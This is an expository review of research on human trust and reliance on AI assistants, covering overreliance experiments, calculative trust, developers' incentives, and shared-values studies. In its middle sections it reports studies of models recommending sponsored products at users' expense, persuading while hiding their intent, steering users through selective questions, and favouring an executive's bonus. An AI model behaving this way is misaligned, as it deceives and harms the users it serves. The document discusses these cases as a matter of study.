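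These results do not show that operators weighed effort or the consequences of a mistake. They could have followed whichever feeling was stronger. The people in the same plant who kept working by hand until the process failed catastrophically either badly overrated their own skill or were not weighing these things at all. A better test would change the effort or the stakes while keeping the system's accuracy the same.

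### Making errors cheaper to find

A person can also check an answer before accepting it. Suppose the assistant shows the pharmacist the passage in the drug reference that supports its answer, and she can check it in two minutes and still be right 95% of the time. In the 30-minute case, her expected time falls to 3.5 minutes, less than if she accepted the answer unchecked or looked everything up. If checking the passage took five minutes, it would be no better than doing the work herself, and she would go back to accepting answers without checking them.

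Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use this reasoning to explain earlier results. Many researchers had expected explanations to help people catch an AI system's mistakes, but experiments kept finding that they did not. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations took too much effort. Following an AI system's written argument about a reading passage, for example, can take as much effort as reading the passage.

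The researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 people recruited online, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the system's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. To keep trust from shifting, the researchers gave no feedback after the training phase and never stated the system's accuracy.

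The drawn route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no reliable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. This fits the rule, because solving a small maze takes little more effort than following the drawn route, while solving a large one takes far more. The fit is imperfect, because the researchers had expected the route to help in the medium mazes too.

People also accepted more wrong suggestions when the system's explanation listed the route in words ("left, up, right") than when it drew the route, and apparently as many as when they had no explanation. In an exploratory study with 15 participants, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong suggestion.

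The researchers also measured what people would pay for an explanation. Participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the suggestion, for 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the lower payment to find the amount that made the two options seem equally good. People gave up about 19 more credits, worth just under two cents, for a drawn route than for a written one.

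Some of this evidence doesn't show people making a strategic choice. A line through a wall is easy to see, so overreliance would fall even if people tried equally hard in every condition. The study that varied the stakes is more informative because it kept the mazes and suggestions the same.

### How strongly people respond to stakes

In that study, 114 participants solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, as the rule predicts. Making errors easier to find by drawing the route apparently had a larger effect than raising the bonus. On the scale of the researchers' statistical models, the drawn route reduced overreliance by 2.47 and the higher bonus reduced it by 0.93.

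The size of the response is harder to reconcile with the rule. In most of the studies, participants earned $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. Checking a suggestion that is right 80% of the time adds at most a fifth of the bonus to expected earnings, which is 10 cents for the higher bonus and 0.2 cents for the lower. If people in the bonus study valued their time at 20 cents a minute and cared only about money, they would check for up to 30 seconds for the higher bonus and less than a second for the lower.

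In the first three studies, a correct answer earned no bonus, yet the people who saw the blue line rejected every wrong suggestion. They must have wanted to be right for other reasons, and a few participants enjoyed the mazes.

The rule can account for pride and enjoyment by including them in L and c, but this makes it hard to refute, because almost any choice fits some value of L. It still makes a testable prediction that overreliance should fall when the stakes rise or checking takes less effort, and it mostly did.

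Participants in these studies stood to lose at most 50 cents on a maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that people may decide differently when the consequences are serious, partly because they do not treat losses and gains alike. A pharmacist who might injure a patient has a much stronger reason to check the AI's answer, but she may also have a long queue, which makes each minute harder to spare.

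### Making people think first

A designer can make it harder for people to rely on an AI without thinking, instead of making its answers easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took this idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic pauses interrupt a doctor's quick judgements. They call such devices cognitive forcing functions.

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. In two of the designs, people saw its advice immediately. In the other three, called forcing designs, people had to decide before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

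The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection helped people reject bad advice but did not make them more accurate overall. When the advice was bad, they still did worse than people who had no advice. Judging by the figures, participants' accuracy when the AI system was right fell from roughly 72% to roughly 67%, so they must also have rejected some good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, and there is no sign that deciding first works better than a pause.

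A pause increases e in the rule, the time and effort of relying on the assistant. If the pharmacist had to wait two minutes for an answer, her threshold in the 30-minute case would rise to 0.85, which equals the assistant's accuracy. If the wait were slightly longer, she would return to her reference books and make fewer errors, but each question would take her 6.5 minutes instead of 4.5. A source she could check in two minutes would improve accuracy by the same amount and save her a minute.

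If she decides before seeing the advice, she has already spent her five minutes, so relying on the assistant no longer saves her effort. She only has to judge whether her answer or the assistant's is more likely to be right.

People may dislike designs that force them to think. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ones that showed advice immediately. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong.

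The experiment also suggests that people are poor at weighing accuracy and effort. Participants without AI chose the right ingredient 42% of the time, while the AI system did so 75% of the time, and following it took less effort. Under the rule, people should therefore accept every suggestion, which would give them a score of 75%, but those with advice scored 56% or 57%. They may not have known how much better the system was than they were.

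Effort is also more of a burden for some people than for others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. When the AI system was wrong, forced reflection raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people with high scores. Among people with low scores, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be due to chance. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the trait to matter in their hard mazes too, but found no such effect. Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that large individual differences, and interactions between trust, workload and risk, make it hard to predict when people will use automation.

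### Relying on a system one does not trust

Because the rule weighs effort as well as accuracy, it allows people to rely on a source they trust less. Some students described doing this in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of eight computer science graduate students who compared human-written and AI-generated explanations of electrical engineering.

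The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, citing the staff's experience and knowledge of where learners struggle. But they said they seldom asked staff for help, because they were afraid of looking incompetent. They used AI because it was private and always available ("If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option", one said), even though they expected it to make mistakes, especially in mathematics.

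Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently, with judgements of competence driving trust and social factors driving reliance. The rule suggests that the two are more closely connected. Suppose a teaching assistant is right 95% of the time and an AI system 80%, and a wrong explanation wastes an hour of a student's time. Asking the teaching assistant then saves nine minutes on average through greater accuracy. A student who would give up more than nine minutes to avoid the wait and the embarrassment should use the AI system. If the system's accuracy fell to 50%, asking the teaching assistant would save 27 minutes, and more students would presumably overcome their reluctance. Trust would still influence their choice, along with these social factors.

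With only eight participants, the study cannot show how common this behaviour is, and the researchers recorded what students said about their habits without observing them. One student admitted to using AI "way more than I probably should", and so does not seem to have weighed the choice carefully and been satisfied with it. Students may give too much weight to convenience because they feel the relief of avoiding an awkward conversation immediately but may not discover a misunderstanding until an exam.

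### Misjudging the odds

Someone who applied the rule perfectly could still choose badly if her values for p and q were wrong. Suppose the pharmacist loses 300 minutes to each error and thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 85%. She will accept its answers and lose an average of 45 minutes on each, though she would lose only 20 by looking them up. She could also overrate her own accuracy. If she is right only 80% of the time when she looks things up, she loses an average of 65 minutes per answer and would do better to accept the assistant's answers.

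Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied such judgements among people who strongly wanted to win. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems, built on now-outdated models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, any player or AI system could buzz in and answer alone. A correct answer earned ten points and a chance at bonus questions, but a wrong answer given too early lost five points and shut the whole team out. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game, so they had to decide whether to delegate before they knew what it would answer.

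AI systems were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and people on 20.0%. AI systems averaged 5.6 points per buzz and people 7, excluding bonus questions and assuming that every wrong answer lost the team five points. An AI teammate was therefore useful when nobody else on the team knew the answer, but harmful when it buzzed before someone who did.

Teams handled this trade-off fairly well. They muted AI teammates less when the AIs had recently been accurate, and up to 30% more on topics where AI systems did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Their timing was worse, with only 9% of muting decisions coming at the best moment and 73% coming too late, sometimes after wrong answers had already lost the team points.

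Gor and colleagues treat late muting as overreliance, but that standard is harsh because it assumes perfect foresight. A team that knows nothing about an AI system has to watch it play before it can estimate p, so some of the points it loses are unavoidable. The team that muted too aggressively made a clearer mistake, because it gave up the chance to see when its AI teammates could help.

On the bonus questions, teams agreed on an answer before seeing the answers of two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores. They missed correct advice (underreliance) more often than they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, at 3.9% versus 1.7%. When one AI teammate gave the same wrong answer as the team, underreliance rose to 64.5%. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias and found that the strongest teams were particularly prone to it, apparently because they were overconfident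 in their first answers. Some of this underreliance may have been reasonable, since a team with one AI teammate agreeing and one disagreeing sees a two-to-one majority for its own answer and cannot know that the majority is wrong.

The players lacked a good estimate of p for each question. When people and AI systems disagreed, picking the answer by its confidence score worked little better than chance, so the scores did not supply the estimate they should have. Players also gave weight to poor signs of accuracy, such as quotations in an explanation, when the coherence of the reasoning was more informative. They improved with practice, and the share of wrong answers on bonus questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

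### Whether calculated reliance is trust

Williamson, the economist who preferred to speak of calculated risk, would have said that none of these people were trusting anything. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), he discusses a loan that the sociologist James Coleman had used as an example of trust. A Norwegian shipowner needed money to pay for repairs at an Amsterdam shipyard, and a London merchant bank lent him £200,000 after a telephone call, with no contract. Coleman explained the loan as a bet, which a rational person places when

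p / (1 − p) > possible loss / possible gain

Here p is the probability that the borrower repays. If the bank stood to lose £200,000 or gain £10,000, it would need odds of repayment better than 20 to 1, or a probability above 95%.

Williamson replied that if the odds explain the loan, the word "trust" adds nothing to the explanation and can wrongly suggest that the lender relied on more than calculation. He called calculative trust "a contradiction in terms". He reserved the word for close relationships, in which people do not monitor each other, are inclined to forgive, and do not reconsider the relationship with each transaction. The pharmacist who recalculates whenever the stakes change does not trust in this sense.

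Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, thinks the objection applies much more widely than Williamson applied it. It covers even the definition by Mayer and colleagues, because a willingness to be vulnerable that rests on expectations about the other party is still a way of weighing risk. Cohen defines trust as relying on someone's commitment, and allows that a person may have calculated reasons for doing so. A firm that goes without a contract because its partner stands to profit from the deal is betting. If it relies on the partner's promise instead, it is trusting the partner, even if it considered the risks before accepting the promise. Software makes no promises, so on this definition the pharmacist might trust the company behind her assistant but could only bet on the assistant itself.

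Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, argues the opposite, that trust is inescapably calculative. If so, Williamson's contradiction disappears, but experiments could no longer test for a difference between trust and calculation.

The dispute matters less for explaining behaviour. A larger bonus made people in the maze study accept fewer of the AI system's mistakes, whether or not they trusted it. A designer who wants to reduce overreliance can use that result without settling the dispute.

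Williamson's objection is stronger against calculation as an explanation of trust. If trust is an attitude, as in Lee and See's definition, the closest term in the rule is p, and neither effort nor stakes change p. When an error would take up 300 minutes instead of 30, the pharmacist stops relying on an assistant that she still believes is right 85% of the time. The rule explains how she acts on that belief but not how she came to hold it. Incentives can affect p, because she would have a reason to lower it if she learned that the vendor profits from certain answers.

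## Judging whose interests the system serves

The political theorist Russell Hardin based his account of trust on inferences about incentives, like the pharmacist's about her vendor. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he calls it trust as encapsulated interest, in which I trust you because "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces the passage.

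### Hardin's argument

Suppose the pharmacist trusts a wholesaler to send her fresh stock. Hardin's account explains her trust in four steps:

1. The wholesaler values the continuation of its relationship with her.
2. It would endanger that relationship if it neglected her interest in fresh stock.
3. It therefore has a reason of its own to take her interest into account.
4. She believes all this, so she trusts the wholesaler in this matter.

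Hardin does not state the second step, but the argument needs it. If she had no other supplier, or could not tell old stock from new, the wholesaler could neglect her and still keep her business. The conclusion also applies only to the matter at hand. The wholesaler has no such reason to tell her that a competitor charges less.

Knowing another party's interests is not always enough for trust. In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Farrell (2004) repeats Hardin's example of a man who holds a gun to someone's head. The gunman is so certain his victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying that trust becomes irrelevant.

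A narrow incentive is also different from encapsulated interest. The penalty for each missed drug interaction in the earlier example gives a vendor a reason to catch interactions but no reason to avoid false alarms, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to warn about almost everything. A vendor that wants the hospital to renew its contract has a reason to reduce both kinds of error, because both annoy the hospital.

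### The model, its developer and the organisation that deploys it

With an AI assistant, the user has at least three parties to consider, rather than just one as with the wholesaler. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, separate trust in an assistant from trust in its developers, and add that one company may build a model that another turns into a product.

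| Party | Does it value the relationship? | What the user has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Not in any obvious sense | Whether its training and instructions make its answers serve her |
| The developer | Yes, if it earns money from her use | Whether it earns more by helping her or by doing something else |
| The deploying organisation | Yes, if it needs her as a customer or employee | Whether its instructions to the model put her interests or its own first |

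Hardin's first step does not hold for the model, because the model loses nothing if the pharmacist stops using it. Its behaviour can still favour someone's interests, and those may not be the user's.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tests the business advice models give when an executive stands to gain from one of the options. In one trial, a company's projected operating income was $30,000 short of the target that would earn its chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The model's reasoning included the point that cancelling a research programme would save $75,000 and so secure the bonus. The paper reports that models may openly offer such a bonus as a business reason, without treating it as a conflict of interest. An employee who reads such advice therefore has to judge whether it serves the company or only its chief executive.

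Hardin's argument fits developers better. Manzini and colleagues point out that developers have an incentive to align their assistants with users' interests, because this encourages people to adopt their products and stay loyal. However, a developer can want to keep a user without wanting what is good for her. If its income grows with the time people spend in conversation, it gains when the pharmacist asks ten questions, but she wants one correct answer so she can get back to her queue. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) calls this a conflict of interest. According to the paper, a developer can train without conflict on feedback that tracks users' benefit, but an interest in engagement may shape the assistant at users' expense, for instance by making it flatter them.

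Interests can also partly overlap. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes shopping sites that charge sellers a share of the price and so earn more when people buy more expensive versions of a product. The sites also want to satisfy customers well enough to keep them.

Suppose a shopping site takes 10% of each sale and can steer a customer from £40 headphones to a £60 pair, which earns it an extra £2. If it expects £50 in fees from a customer who returns, steering her is profitable as long as it lowers her chance of returning by less than four percentage points. The steering may well drive her away, but only if she notices it. Hardin's second step therefore depends on whether users can tell when a system neglects their interests.

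The hospital that deploys the pharmacist's AI assistant shares her wish to prevent bleeds. It may also want her to dispense cheaper drugs or create a record that protects it in court. She may find these aims acceptable, but she can't take them into account unless she knows about them.

### What people believe about AI companies

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by The Decoder, only 5% of US adults said that organisations representing their interests were leading the development of AI. Another 47% said they were not, and 48% gave neither answer. The poll also found that 76% thought companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI.

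These answers show that people have views about whose interests AI serves, but those views cannot explain all their trust in it. Even if all of the 5% who said that AI's leaders represented them were among the 21% who mostly trusted AI-generated information, at least three-quarters of the 21% did not say so. This is some evidence against the idea that trust in AI requires a belief in encapsulated interest. It does not refute the idea, because the question was about AI development in general, and a company can have good reason to give its customers accurate information without representing their wider interests.

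Other surveys measure distrust of the companies more directly but provide less evidence about its cause. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that trust in technology companies fell by three percentage points in Edelman's latest annual survey. Trust in these companies was about 30 points lower in the United States than in China, and the gap was wider for AI companies. Trust in nearly every kind of institution fell, including health care and education, so the decline may not reflect anything people learned about technology companies' incentives. According to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), surveys in Europe and the United States show distrust of both AI and the executives who promote it.

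None of these surveys shows that beliefs about a company's interests change how much people trust its product. People may instead think badly of a company because they dislike its assistant.

### Trust games with an AI partner

Economists study trust between people with a game that gives both players a financial interest. One player decides how much money to send to a partner, and the partner decides how much to return. Suppose the first player has $10 and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. If she sends it all, her partner receives $30. If he then returns $15, she gains $5 and he keeps $15. Because he could have kept everything, economists take the amount she sends as a measure of her trust and the amount he returns as a measure of his trustworthiness.

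Some researchers have put an AI system in the partner's place. Everett and colleagues warn that this changes the meaning of the game, because AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. Returning $15 is a sacrifice for a human partner but not for software.

The amount that people send to an AI partner is also an ambiguous measure of trust. One player might send little because she expects to get little back. Another might expect a fair return but still send little because she sees no point in giving money to a machine. A third might send everything because she assumes that software cannot be greedy. The second player may trust the AI system as much as the third does, even though she sends less.

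If the partners play once and never meet again, the game does not test Hardin's account even between people, because neither has a relationship to value. Researchers could test it better by running several rounds and telling a random half of the players that the system's developer keeps whatever the AI partner does not return. The partner would return the same amounts in both groups. If the players who knew about the developer's share sent less, it would most likely be because of what they inferred about its interests, although some might just dislike enriching a company.

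### Trust in systems that favour the user

People who trust a system because it serves their interests may not care how it affects others. Everett and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ng in which people put more trust in self-driving cars that protect their passengers than in those that protect pedestrians. They also cite *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, as finding that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves.

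The dilemma arises because people's interests depend on whether they are inside or outside the car. Suppose a car must either kill five pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its only passenger. Someone equally likely to be any of the six would have a five-in-six chance of dying if the car protected its passenger and a one-in-six chance if it swerved, so she should want everyone's cars to swerve. But once she knows she will be the passenger, she is safer in a car that protects her.

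Lee and See define trust in terms of help with the trusting person's own goals, so a passenger is not mistaken to trust a car more if it protects her. Ng's finding fits the interest-based account well, but it is harder to explain by shared values unless passengers sincerely believe that cars should put them first.

Self-interest may also affect what people believe about right and wrong. In a 2025 study by Miazek and Bocian, people were less likely to see an AI system as immoral or unjust when they gained from its unfair decision. A job applicant favoured by a biased screening system might sincerely rate it as fair. This makes it harder to tell the accounts apart with questionnaires, because a high integrity score may partly reflect what the respondent has gained. Researchers could reduce the problem by also asking people who have nothing to gain or lose from the decision.

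A system can appeal to people because it helps them break a rule. Everett and colleagues describe a die-rolling experiment in which people were more likely to behave dishonestly when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. They suggest that such systems offer psychological distance, deniability and a way to shift moral responsibility. The experiment is evidence about reliance more than trust, since a person may delegate a task because she expects the algorithm to give a dishonest result that benefits her, without believing that it is reliable in other ways.

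### Advertising and sponsored answers

A developer that sells advertising also has a reason to value its relationship with advertisers. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google brought advertising to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. However, the reference list of *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement, "Testing ads in ChatGPT", to February.

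*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites OpenAI's stated emphasis on honesty, minimising harm and user agency. Public commitments like these give users some reason for trust, because a company that breaks them may lose customers. But as with the shopping site, that risk deters the company only if customers would find out.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 56.3% expected advertisements in chatbot responses within a year. Only two people (4.2%) found such advertisements acceptable, while 64.6% found them unacceptable. More than a third of the survey responses mentioned trust and objectivity, and one participant worried that people often miss hidden advertisements because they trust AI. A survey this small can't show how common these views are, but it does show that some people connect a chatbot's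 commercial interests with whether they can trust its answers.

Their concern has some basis. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions nudged them towards it. The instructions came from the operator, the organisation that deploys the model, so a user who trusted the model's developer could still have received bad advice.

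*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) examines whether shoppers notice such influence. Some participants chose books from an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and others chose by talking to a chatbot. One version of the chatbot placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, while another tried to persuade people to choose them. To test whether people valued their choices, the researchers let them keep the book or take a dollar instead. In a second study, the researchers added a "Sponsored" label and a warning in one condition and told the chatbot to hide its intent in another.

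The researchers asked participants which products they thought the system had promoted, then calculated what share of those products were sponsored. The average score was 17.9% with active persuasion and 9.5% when the chatbot hid its intent. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, so the averages reflect both how many people noticed bias and how accurately they identified the sponsored products. An average of about 18% could mean that 18% of people named only sponsored books and everyone else noticed nothing, or that 36% reported some promotion but only half the books they named were sponsored. Either way, most people failed to identify the influence, and detection was low in every condition.

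### Whether a conflict shows in the output

A single answer is usually weak evidence of whose interests an assistant serves, because an honest assistant will sometimes recommend a sponsor's product too. Suppose the pharmacist thinks there is a 20% chance that her assistant favours one manufacturer. An honest assistant would recommend that manufacturer's product in the 30% of cases where it is the best choice, and a biased one would recommend it in 50% of cases. After one such recommendation, her estimate should rise only from 20% to about 29%.

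A tester who asked the assistant 1,000 similar questions would expect about 300 recommendations for that manufacturer from an honest system and 500 from a biased one. The difference would be obvious if the tester knew how often the product was really the best choice. Someone with many answers and an independent standard may therefore easily detect bias that an ordinary user cannot see. Users can sometimes apply such a standard themselves. A traveller who looks up fares elsewhere will discover that the sponsored flight costs twice as much, but she is then using information from outside the assistant's answer.

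Even a careful check of the recommendations would miss some influence. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a shopping assistant that favours a sponsor through the questions it asks. Suppose a customer wants a blood pressure monitor and the assistant asks how much she cares about battery life, which is the sponsored monitor's main strength. It never asks about her arm size, although a cuff that fits matters more to her. The assistant then honestly recommends the best monitor for someone who wants a long battery life, and its answer doesn't conflict with anything she told it.

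The paper studies this possibility in a synthetic test, where only the choice of questions changes and the part of the system that makes the recommendation receives no information about the sponsor. The test involved no real shoppers, and the paper makes no claim about how much such questions harm consumers. But it shows why a tester would have to examine the whole conversation, as well as the questions the assistant could have asked but did not.

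Users may be able to protect themselves without detecting a conflict of interest. *Just Ask for a Table* tests four instructions that a person without technical skills could add to a request. Its main result is that a prompt of thirty tokens (words or parts of words) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table may help because it puts the alternatives side by side. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* describes a similar tactic, in which people rephrase a query so that a site interprets it as they want, but the site may respond by inferring their original meaning. Users must suspect a problem before they try either tactic, and those who trust the system have little reason to suspect one.

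Ordinary users therefore cannot reliably detect a conflict of interest from the output alone. This weakens Hardin's argument where it depends on the developer's fear of losing users. In the headphone example, if customers never notice that the site steers them, the site gains £2 each time and loses nothing. A developer may still behave well out of principle, or because it fears journalists and regulators, but its relationship with each user gives it less reason to do so.

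### Competence together with alignment

Manzini and colleagues argue that users' trust in an assistant is justified only if the assistant can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the users' values and interests. Its developers must therefore be competent enough to build such an assistant and have the motives and commitments to align it. This idea of alignment covers both what Mayer and colleagues call integrity and what they call benevolence.

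Encapsulated interest meets only part of this standard, because a developer with a motive to serve users may still lack the skill to do so. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant trained on non-experts' posts in an online health forum. Its developer may sincerely want to give patients good advice, and may lose them if the advice is bad, but the assistant could still be persuasive and unsafe. A patient who trusted the assistant because of its developer's interests would be making a mistake, even if she understood those interests correctly.

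The standard also allows for motives other than self-interest. A developer might serve its users because it has committed to doing so, even when neglecting them would earn it more. So on this view, encapsulated interest is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for justified trust. Hardin's account may still describe how some people come to trust AI, since people can base their trust on a poor argument.

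Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that is reasonable given the user's evidence from trust that the system deserves. In their example, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. Her trust is misplaced, but it might be reasonable if her holidays have all been good and she does not know about the payments. Unlike the developer, she does not know what the system optimises for or how it was tested.

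Better design cannot remove this imbalance. Manzini and colleagues therefore call for evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and oversight by outside bodies such as regulators and auditors. Such evidence partly replaces trust, because users who can see that an independent body has verified a claim don't have to rely as heavily on the developer's motives. Manzini and colleagues consider internal practices insufficient because commercial goals can put pressure on them. All six worked at Google, which develops AI assistants, so the outside oversight they support would apply to their own employer.

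Other proposals try to change the interests themselves. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that a conversational agent has no fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in someone else's best interests, as a guardian must for a child. It proposes a similar standard that would require agents to disclose conflicts of interest and might have them decline to answer when a conflict was serious enough. The low detection scores in the book experiment, which included a condition with a label and a warning, suggest that disclosure alone may not be enough.

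*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* places the duty on developers instead. It argues that correcting an assistant's behaviour does not remove the conflict, because the developer still has an interest in engagement and controls the features that affect users. It recommends independent review of how developers train and evaluate their systems.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell* proposes that a general assistant compare products on the buyer's behalf, while merchants use separate sales agents that disclose their commercial purpose. This would make Hardin's question easier to answer, because the buyer would know which agent was supposed to be working for her. She would still need evidence that the merchants were not also paying the general assistant's developer.

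## Shared values and moral norms

A man phones a pharmacy and asks what medicines his adult daughter is taking. The pharmacist's AI assistant has answered hundreds of questions about drug interactions but none from a caller like this, so its record on those questions doesn't help her predict its response. Its developer has no obvious stake in the answer either. The pharmacist still expects the assistant to keep the daughter's details private, because last month it refused to tell a salesman which doctors prescribed his product. She concluded that it shares her view that patients' privacy matters more than being obliging.

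On the shared-values account, a person comes to trust a system by working out its priorities from what it says and does and comparing them with her own. If they match, she expects it to act acceptably in situations that are new to both of them. Priorities here are patterns in how a system chooses between competing aims, so a system can have them without wanting anything.

### What reveals a system's priorities

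Most tasks reveal little about a system's priorities because they don't require it to choose between them. Suppose the pharmacist thinks it equally likely that her assistant puts safety first or speed first. When the safe answer is also the quick one, both kinds of system would give it, so she could see a thousand such answers without learning which kind she has.

A conflict between safety and speed is more informative. Suppose that in such conflicts a safety-first system asks her to hold the prescription nine times in ten, and a speed-first system three times in ten. One request to hold raises her estimate that the assistant puts safety first from 50% to 75%. She should then expect it to request a hold in 75% of new conflicts, up from 60%, including those over drugs it has never dealt with.

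A track record is evidence only about the kind of task that produced it. An inference from values can extend to a new kind of case, but it assumes that the same priorities govern both. The assistant may have refused the salesman because the hospital's instructions contain a rule about salesmen, and that rule would not protect the daughter.

### Trust and confidence

Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, psychologists who study how the public judges the managers of technological risks, call these two kinds of expectation trust and confidence. Trust rests on the judgement that another party has similar intentions or values, while confidence is a belief, based on experience or evidence, that events will turn out as expected. The thousand correct warnings give the pharmacist confidence, and the refusal to help the salesman gives her trust. Luhmann used "confidence" differently, to mean not considering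 the alternatives. Lee and See's definition of trust covers both of Earle and Siegrist's terms, since either can lead a person to expect help.

Earle and Siegrist also argued, in 2006, that beliefs about a party's values affect how people interpret its performance. The pharmacist may see a false alarm as excessive care if she believes that her assistant puts patients first, or as self-protection if she believes that its makers mainly fear lawsuits.

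The idea that shared values build trust comes from research on people and institutions. Yokoi's doctoral thesis, *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討* (on what determines trust in self-driving cars), traces it to a 1995 book by Earle and George Cvetkovich. They argued that people trust a party that shares the values they consider important in how it sees a problem, what it aims for and how it pursues that aim. In a later study, Colorado residents who thought their values were closer to a federal agency's trusted it more to manage wildfires. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018), in *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust*, noted that engineering studies had linked trust in AI to perceived ability and integrity, but few researchers had examined value similarity.

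### Five agents and a hostage

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) tried to directly vary how similar an AI agent's values were to a participant's. The 89 participants, aged 22 to 32, first completed a questionnaire that ranked ten basic values, such as security, tradition, power and benevolence. They then imagined entering a building to rescue a hostage, with advice from five AI agents. The first agent promoted a participant's two highest-ranked values, the second the next two, and so on.

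All five agents reported that they had searched the place and found traces of gunpowder, and all recommended protective gear. They differed only in the rest of their advice. An agent that promoted security and self-direction told the participant to hand the kidnapper over to the police, but let the participant choose the equipment. Participants therefore had no factual reason to think one agent more competent than another.

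After receiving each agent's advice, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it. The two ratings correlated at 0.46, and value similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. When participants chose one agent to take into the building, more than 72% picked the one they had rated highest on both.

However, the manipulation failed. Participants saw the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first, which was supposed to match them best. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore set aside the five levels and analysed only participants' ratings. Since people rated value similarity and trust immediately after the same piece of advice, anyone who simply liked the advice could have rated the agent highly on both. The result shows that perceived value similarity and trust are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

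The failure may be informative. Earle and Cvetkovich's account concerns values that matter to the problem at hand, and a general questionnaire may be a poor guide to those. Someone who ranks pleasure highly in general, for example, may not want an adviser who promotes it during a hostage rescue.

### Trading health against time

In Bhat, Lyons and colleagues' *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), saving time conflicted with protecting a simulated soldier's health. Twenty-four University of Michigan students searched 40 sites in a simulated town for threats. At each site, an AI agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds. Without it, the soldier lost five points of health if a threat was present, as it was at 23 of the sites.

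Each participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the agent. One version had fixed priorities and assumed that the participant shared them. Another learned the participant's priorities from their choices but still based its recommendations on its own. The third learned the participant's priorities and adopted them.

| | Fixed priorities | Learned the user's priorities but kept its own | Adopted the user's priorities |
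|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Choices that matched the recommendation, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload score | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The version that adopted participants' priorities earned much more trust and agreement, and participants found the work less demanding. They also thought they performed better with it, but the differences in actual performance were not statistically significant.

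The second row does not show that shared values make people rely on a system more. Bhat and colleagues report that participants' own ways of choosing were very similar in all three missions, probably because the screen gave them enough information to decide for themselves. Agreement rose by about seven choices out of 40 because the agent had adopted the participants' priorities, but its advice apparently changed little of what they did.

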